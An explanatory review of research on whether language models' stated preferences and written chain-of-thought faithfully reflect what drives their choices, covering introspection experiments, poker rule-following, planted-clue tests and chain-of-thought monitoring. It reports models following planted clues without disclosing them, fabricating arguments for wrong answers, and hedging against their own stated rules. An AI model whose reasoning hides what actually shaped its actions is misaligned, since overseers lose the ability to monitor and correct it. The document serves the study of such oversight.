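When a model names safety as its main reason for choosing a drug, its answer may reflect something about how it made the decision, or only what people usually look for in a drug. Freedman and Toni did not compare the models' answers with those of an outsider who saw the same options and choice.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

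The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not detectably better at recognising which tendencies were their own. The study measured rates of behaviour, not weights, so it doesn't show that reports of weights are equally generic, but it does suggest a control for them. If the delivery robot's model reports that avoiding collisions matters much more than saving time, a researcher should also ask it how delivery robots in general would weigh the two, and compare the answers.

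In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem by giving models preference weights that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 example choices per character and did not include the weights.

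The models learned the intended weights well. Weights estimated by logistic regression on new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see any of their own choices, so they could not infer the answer from them, but their stated weights still correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For the same models without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the explanation.

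Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then repeated the process with the halves swapped. They also tested reports of the models' native weights, which the models used for 100 new characters (such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal) without any training on what those characters wanted. The table gives the correlations between stated and revealed weights before and after the models were trained to report.

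| Weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights from training | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Native weights | 0.46, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.70 |

The gain on native weights matters most in practice, because an ordinary model's weights are native, but it is also the harder result to interpret. An outsider could guess what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, and the researchers did not measure how accurate such guesses would be. Some of the gain may come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving price a negative number when cheaper is better. A correlation of 0.71 also means the reports account for only about half of the variation in the weights.

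### Accurate reports with a separate cause

A report can be accurate without depending on the weight it describes. Suppose an engineer sets w = 80 in the delivery robot's planner and also writes "a collision counts as 80 minutes" in a file that the robot reads aloud when someone asks how it weighs collisions. The answer is correct, but the robot will still report 80 if someone later lowers the planner's weight to 20 without changing the file.

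Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that training a language model on examples of Macbeth's choices might change how it chooses and, separately, how it describes Macbeth's tastes. They call this causal bypassing, because the training affects the report without going through the weights the model uses to choose. A stored description may be accurate in familiar situations, but training can't supply one for every new situation, where people most need a reliable report.

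Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment with random weights the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They agree that the models could not have inferred their weights from the question but, like Plunkett and colleagues themselves, point out that the models might be retrieving a stored fact about their preferences. They reserve "introspection" for the more demanding case in which a model represents its own processing as such and reports from that representation.

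An engineer who relies on a model's report of how much weight it gives a consideration probably needs only for the report to change when that weight changes. This requires the choice and the report to draw on the same source.

### Looking for a shared source

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that source. They repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained the models on the characters' choices alone, leaving each original network unchanged and training only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to its layers.

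Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its new weights, and only late in training. The table shows correlations at two points in one training run.

| | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Stated weights and revealed weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model's choices improved modestly between these two versions, while its reports went from nearly useless to quite accurate, so testing only its choices would have missed the improvement in its reports.

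The difference seems to depend on where the preferences are stored among the network's layers, which process input one after another. When the researchers removed adapters layer by layer, the removals affected the later version's choices and reports five or six layers earlier in the network than they affected the earlier version's. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough to reach the layers that put things into words.

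An experiment on a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, supports this. After researchers trained all 40 of its layers, the model could not report how much weight it gave each factor in its decisions. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when they trained only later layers.

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the network. They trained 32 small adapters on top of each of the two versions of the large model, one per new character. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on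 layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

The researchers checked these estimated scores by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of its effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This overlap is the best evidence so far that a model's stated weights can come from the weights it uses, because causal bypassing would give no reason to expect so much of it.

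The evidence concerns groups of models, and the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't be used to confirm that any one model's report is accurate. All the accurate reporters were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions might contribute to the gap. A comparison of 100 characters within the earlier version avoids this problem, but it found a correlation of only about 0.2 between similarity and accurate reporting, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Some models might also report accurately without using the shared parts, which Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulation.

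Some details of these results may not hold for other models. In Gemma-4 models, accurate reporting again appeared only at the largest size tested, 31 billion parameters, but it did not lag behind the choices. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models ended up tending to run opposite to their weights, and nobody has explained why.

### Choices with nothing hidden

In all the experiments that compared stated and revealed weights, the models' reports were informative about the weights but often wrong in detail. The reports are therefore a good source of hypotheses to test. For example, an engineer who reads that collisions mattered most can change the collision figure in the prompt and see whether the route changes.

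The experiments also described every option fully. The prompts stated that a condo had high ceilings or that a drug was highly effective, so the model never had to estimate an unobserved fact. If the delivery robot's prompt gives the corridor's expected collisions as 0.1, the model likewise doesn't need to form a belief about the crowd, which it could get wrong or misreport.

When a crowd may be hidden, comparing a model's reported weight with the weight fitted to its choices can fail, because researchers can infer only the product of belief and weight from those choices. Suppose the prompt puts the chance of a crowd at 20%, but the model acts as if it were 40% and counts a collision as 40 minutes. A researcher who assumed that the model believed the prompt would fit a weight of 80 minutes and mark the model's accurate report of 40 as false.

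To avoid this, researchers have to measure the belief as well as the weight. They can hide something whose probability they can calculate, such as a playing card, and ask the model how likely each possibility is.

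## Whether written reasoning determines the action

Poker players can't see each other's cards, but a program can calculate how likely a hand is to win. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's belief about its hand with the calculated probability, and check whether the model acts on its own belief.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Unlike an explanation written afterward, this text can affect the action, because the model's output depends on what it has already written. Suppose the delivery robot's language model writes, "The chance of a crowd is 0.69, so the corridor costs 17.8 and the detour costs 10. I should take the cheaper route. Decision: detour." An engineer might assume that this calculation produced the detour. Such assumptions are common. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) counts 27 recent papers on autonomous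 systems that used written reasoning, 17 of which treated it as a way to interpret the model.

The assumption is wrong if the estimate is inaccurate, if the conclusion does not follow from the estimate and the rule, or if the robot does something other than what it concluded. It is also wrong if every line is correct but the robot would have taken the detour whatever it wrote.

### A poker hand from estimate to action

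Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine private cards with shared cards on the table. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (pay to stay in) or raise (bet more). In one version of the experiment, the model had to write four lines before acting:

- its equity, which is roughly its chance of winning
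- the pot odds, which are the price of a call divided by the size of the pot after paying it
- the rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call
- its decision

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Those odds would fit a call of 10 chips into a pot of 50 (10/60 ≈ 0.167). If nobody bet again, that call would gain 15.2 chips on average (0.42 × 60 − 10), while folding would gain nothing. The rule requires a raise whenever equity is above 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05). The model wrote out this rule correctly but called, citing its hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

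The estimate was reasonable and the model carried out its decision, so only the step from the rule to the decision failed. Someone who read the first three lines would have predicted a raise.

To judge the decisions, Wang estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and applied the same rule to it. Haiku's decisions matched the resulting decisions in 62.1% of 1,928 cases. The table shows where the errors came from for Haiku and for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before it answers.

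| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Of Haiku's 218 breaches of the rule, 99.5% were too cautious, usually a call where the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so the cause must be hedging. Hedging is plausible, but a model can only break an instruction to raise by being too cautious. If the rule usually called for a raise, most breaches would have been cautious whatever the cause.

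Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically, without remarking on the quality of its hand. Breaches fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which supports the hedging explanation. But the new instruction also required the model to raise above the threshold, "even with a weak-looking hand", so some of the improvement may come from pushing the model towards raising rather than from making it follow rules more closely in general.

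In the last step, from decision to action, Haiku contradicted its labelled decision in only 0.7% of cases. This is an easy test, since the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. When Wang instead searched the model's free text for phrases like "should raise" and took the last one as its decision, the apparent rate of contradiction was 26.4%. Reasoning often mentions actions that the model goes on to reject, and the search mistook some of these for decisions.

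### What the reference rule can and can't judge

Wang's reference is a simple rule that doesn't always identify the best play. Comparing equity with pot odds shows whether calling beats folding, but whether raising beats calling depends on how the opponents respond. Haiku's call may therefore have been the better play, even though its stated rule didn't support it. The estimate from 500 deals has a standard error of about 0.02, which matters when the rule's margin is only 0.05. If the simulation deals opponents random hands, as such programs often do, the estimate doesn't account for what their bets reveal about their cards.

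Wang points out that whether a decision follows from the model's own numbers doesn't depend on whether the reference is right. This is true of each breach, but the shares in the table do depend on the reference, because Wang counted breaches only among decisions that differed from it. The prompt also supplied the exact wording of the rule, so the model's copying it out is weak evidence that the model had adopted it.

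The reference at least uses no information that the model lacked. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that a fair reference must lack exactly the information that the agent lacks, because otherwise a single score mixes ignorance with failure to act on knowledge. Compared with a reference that could see into the corridor, Robot A (p = 0.2, w = 80) would fall short by 4.8 minutes, the value of perfect information, without making any mistake. A fair reference would take the detour, as A does. If A instead wrote the correct estimate but entered the corridor anyway, its expected cost would be 12 instead of the fair reference's 10, and the difference of 2 would measure its failure to act on what it knew.

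The knowing-doing gap is the failure to act on a correct belief. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and calculated a score for each. The right option scored highest in 89% of the model's rationales, but the model didn't reliably choose it. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models' reasoning about a cancer case mentioned the correct next step, but their final decision didn't reflect it. Some of those models may have mentioned the correct step only to reject it, so this count could overstate the gap in the same way as Wang's phrase search.

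### Planting a clue

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if the model had written something else, or whether it left out an influence. Hint experiments test for omissions by planting an influence that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a clue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
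3. If the model switches to that answer, check whether its reasoning admits using the clue.

The corridor is the better route for the delivery robot at p = 0.2 and w = 40. A researcher could add "preferred route: detour" to the prompt. If the robot then took the detour and wrote only about crowds, its written reasoning would have left out what changed its route.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025), the starting point for recent work, found that when clues changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the clue was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that clues pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases but mentioned using the clues less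 than 2% of the time in most test settings, and they often made up arguments for the wrong answer.

Results since then vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a wrong clue changed the answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek R1 disclosed 74.8% of the clues it followed, nearly twice the rate that Anthropic had found. Young's clues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and a different judge decided what counted as disclosure. The method of judging can change the rate greatly, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 68.3% with one method and 98.9% with another.

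Disclosure rates also varied by type of clue. Models disclosed 79.4% of the clues that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the false claims that they had given the same answer before.

A person who sees only the final answer learns much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young separately searched the models' private reasoning and visible answers for words related to the clue.

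| Where clue-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", could appear in reasoning unrelated to the clue, so the true rate of disclosure is probably lower. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning traces contained such a word, but none of the 819 answers did. A faithful chain of thought does not help the delivery robot's customer if they see only the final message.

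Newer closed models also follow clues without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found that all eleven models they tested followed simple clues, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 left its use of clues unmentioned most often. However, its developer shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

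### When the clue is correct

Those experiments measured how often models disclosed wrong clues. In August 2026, tests of thirty models also included correct clues, and every model disclosed these less often than wrong ones. The median difference was about 34 percentage points.

Some of this gap has innocent explanations. A correct clue may lead a model to a real argument that supports the answer without the clue. When the researchers counted any mention of the clue, even if the argument didn't depend on it, the median gap fell to about 21 points. A model may also find the correct answer by itself on a second attempt. When they dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without help, the gap was 19 points. The number of cases was often small, because a correct clue can change an answer only on questions the model first got wrong, but the gap was in the same direction for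 all thirty models. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful clues in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A likely reason is that a wrong clue conflicts with the model's own working, which leaves a discrepancy to explain. Dhoot and colleagues saw this in an early version of the open model OLMo-3. It often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the planted answer was different, and described deferring to it. After further training on preferred responses, the model followed wrong clues less often, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present that argument as its own.

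A hidden influence is therefore hardest to find when the action is right, as with the leftover charging-station rule. If the delivery robot's prompt contains the note "preferred route: detour" and its sensor detects a crowd, the robot can give a good argument for avoiding the crowd without mentioning the note. If the sensor instead reads "clear", the robot may still take the detour because of the note.

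Training can encourage a model to rely on information that its written reasoning leaves out. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems that came with clues, 75% of which were correct. A model that always followed the clue could therefore get about 75% of the problems right without doing any arithmetic. During training, the model followed wrong clues more and more often, but it still rarely mentioned them.

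Asking models to disclose clues can create new problems. In tests of eleven models on more than 9,000 cases, the models almost never mentioned clues unprompted but reported noticing them when asked directly. When instructed to report any clues, they did so, but they also reported clues that weren't there, and their accuracy fell.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a clue can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a network computed. In some models, more than half of the reasoning flagged as unfaithful counts as faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a falsehood, but whether an omission is harmless depends on what the listener needs to know. If the note changed the robot's route, an engineer who wants to prevent the next wrong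 detour needs to know about the note.

### Deleting one step

A different way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. They tested 16 models on up to six kinds of task.

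| Model | Task | Deletions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | Medical questions | 1.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | School maths | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | School maths | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | School maths | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write reasoning they don't use, but this doesn't follow from the deletions alone. Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of the maths problems correctly without written reasoning and 96% with it, so it clearly needed to write something, even though it could nearly always do without any one sentence.

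Deleting one step of an argument may leave the conclusion unchanged because another step also supports it. Suppose the delivery robot starts from p = 0.2 with w = 40 and writes down two "crowded" readings from its 90% accurate sensor. Together they give p = 0.95, and the robot takes the detour. Deleting either reading leaves p = 0.69, which still favours the detour. Deleting both returns p to 0.2, and the robot should take the corridor. The deletion test would therefore score each sentence as unnecessary when removed alone, even though the two together fully determine the route.

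Basu and Chakraborty reply that so much redundancy is implausible. They argue that if a model has k separate lines of argument, deleting a step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. They infer from GPT-5.4's 0.1% that it would need at least 1,000 lines of argument, but their formula makes 1,000 the maximum. For the delivery robot, two readings are enough that no single deletion matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models recover answers from the remaining steps after researchers alter one, and attributes this to redundancy.

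Another weakness of the test is that the model sees the question again, so it can work out a deleted step afresh. If the robot's prompt still lists both readings, deleting the sentences about them removes no information. High scores can also come from misread answers. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted answers on one task, Claude Opus's score fell from 73% to 3.5%. When they showed o4-mini one sentence of reasoning at a time, it gave its original answer about film reviews only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, guessing would match about half the time, so the program probably failed to read many of o4-mini's answers. The same failure may explain o4-mini's 88% score on that task.

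### Changing a step and making the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reduce the problem of fresh working by altering a step instead of removing it. They change a number or insert a false claim, delete everything after it, and have the model continue from there. If the final answer is wrong, the error probably carried through. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model, on problems it had solved correctly before the change.

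| Task | Accuracy before any change | Final answer wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps constrained the answer more on tasks that were harder for the model. The researchers had to insert different kinds of error for different tasks, which could have affected the comparison, but the pattern held when they changed only numbers. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the hard arithmetic problems, about 16 times the rate in school maths.

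The model can still refer back to the question, as when it writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". The 40.9% may also be too high, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the change in 40% of one sample of supposed carried-over errors on the hard problems. All three models in the study were small, and the one trained specifically to reason carried over fewer errors.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides evidence about actions instead of exam answers, using agents that moved around simple grid worlds described in text. When the researchers gave an agent the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act, its action matched the transplanted reasoning. For the delivery robot, the same test would insert reasoning from a trip with a "clear" reading into a trip with a "crowded" one. If the robot then enters the corridor,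 the text influenced its route. If it still takes the detour, something outside the text probably decided the route.

### When the model has to write things down

Results from Basu and Chakraborty and from Jia and Mu suggest that written reasoning matters more when a model can't do the task without it. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR, which evaluates AI models, therefore asks in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it doesn't contain everything. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier work also found that reasoning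 tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

Dhoot and colleagues tested this by making the clue harder to use. A simple clue gave a wrong answer directly, in a tag beside the question. A complex clue gave a rule, such as a calculation with remainders, that the model had to apply to find the wrong answer. They tested each model on 60 science questions that it could usually answer. They measured how often the model followed the clue without disclosing it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no clue. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple clues and 5 with complex ones. For most of the other models, it fell close to zero with complex clues. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex clues often, but almost always disclosed doing so.

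A model may have ignored a complex clue because it couldn't solve the clue without writing out the calculation, or because writing out the calculation made it less likely to use the result. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a monitor that read the reasoning would have missed few uses of a complex clue.

Models differ in what they have to write down. Most of the eleven models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed it. Newer models can do more without writing, so a monitoring method that works for one model may not work for its successor. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually disclosed clues they could have worked out without writing, and undisclosed use never exceeded 30% for any model and type of complex clue. This is encouraging, but training could remove the habit because the task doesn't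 require it.

The delivery robot's choice between two routes takes one multiplication and a comparison, which a current model can probably do without writing anything. Its written reasoning could therefore be correct and still have no effect. Planning a trip through 20 corridors that might be crowded would need more intermediate results, so the text would be better evidence of how the robot chose. But even in a difficult task, some influences, such as a preference for passing the charging station or for the first route on a list, take almost no computation and never need to be written down.

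Some influences on a model's action may be in place before the reasoning is written. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes of a model's activations, applied before it had written any reasoning, predicted whether it would use a clue. The probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

### Auditing beliefs before acting

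If written reasoning does guide an agent, correcting it before the agent acts could prevent mistakes. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, present a system called SAVER that works as follows:

1. The language model writes four candidate answers with reasoning, each in a different style, such as starting from evidence or from assumptions.
2. The system picks two that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share the same flaw.
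3. An auditor, which relies on the same kind of model, checks each step for six faults: a missing assumption, an unmet precondition, an unjustified inference, circular reasoning, a contradiction or an overgeneralisation.
4. The system rewrites only the faulty steps and audits the result again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The agent acts on the better candidate and stores it in memory.

In one example, the model had to find how many seats an arena has. It guessed that the number was between 3,500 and 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The auditor flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the system replaced the guess with a figure from a source. A similar audit could also stop the delivery robot from storing a guess about the corridor as a fact.

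The table gives results for the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Method | Steps flagged as faulty | Reasoning with no flagged step | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 27.4% | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| SAVER without auditing | 26.7% | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| SAVER without repair | 37.6% | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 9.1% | 81.4% | 43.7% |

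The full system had far fewer flagged steps, but a large improvement was likely because the same audit procedure guided the repairs and scored the results. Answer accuracy is an independent check, and auditing and repair did not improve it. SAVER's advantage over ordinary reasoning must therefore come from its other parts, perhaps from choosing among several candidates. The repaired steps apparently seldom determined whether the answer was right, though the repairs may instead have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

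Yuan and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful if the available evidence supports it, so a step can be faithful in their sense even if it did not produce the action. Their experiments involved answering questions and checking claims, not acting in a changing environment.

Chattopadhayay and Halder calculate the belief outside the language model, in a Belief-State Engine. They argue that no amount of reasoning over a text log can recover what Bayes' rule provides automatically. This seems too strong, since a model can write out Bayes' rule and apply it to the log. The engine's advantage is that a correct belief doesn't depend on the model doing this properly every time.

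The delivery robot's leftover charging-station rule appears in neither its written reasoning nor its belief, so neither an audit nor an engine would detect it. An engineer could look for the rule by moving the charging station to the corridor and checking whether the robot's route changes while its written reasoning stays the same.
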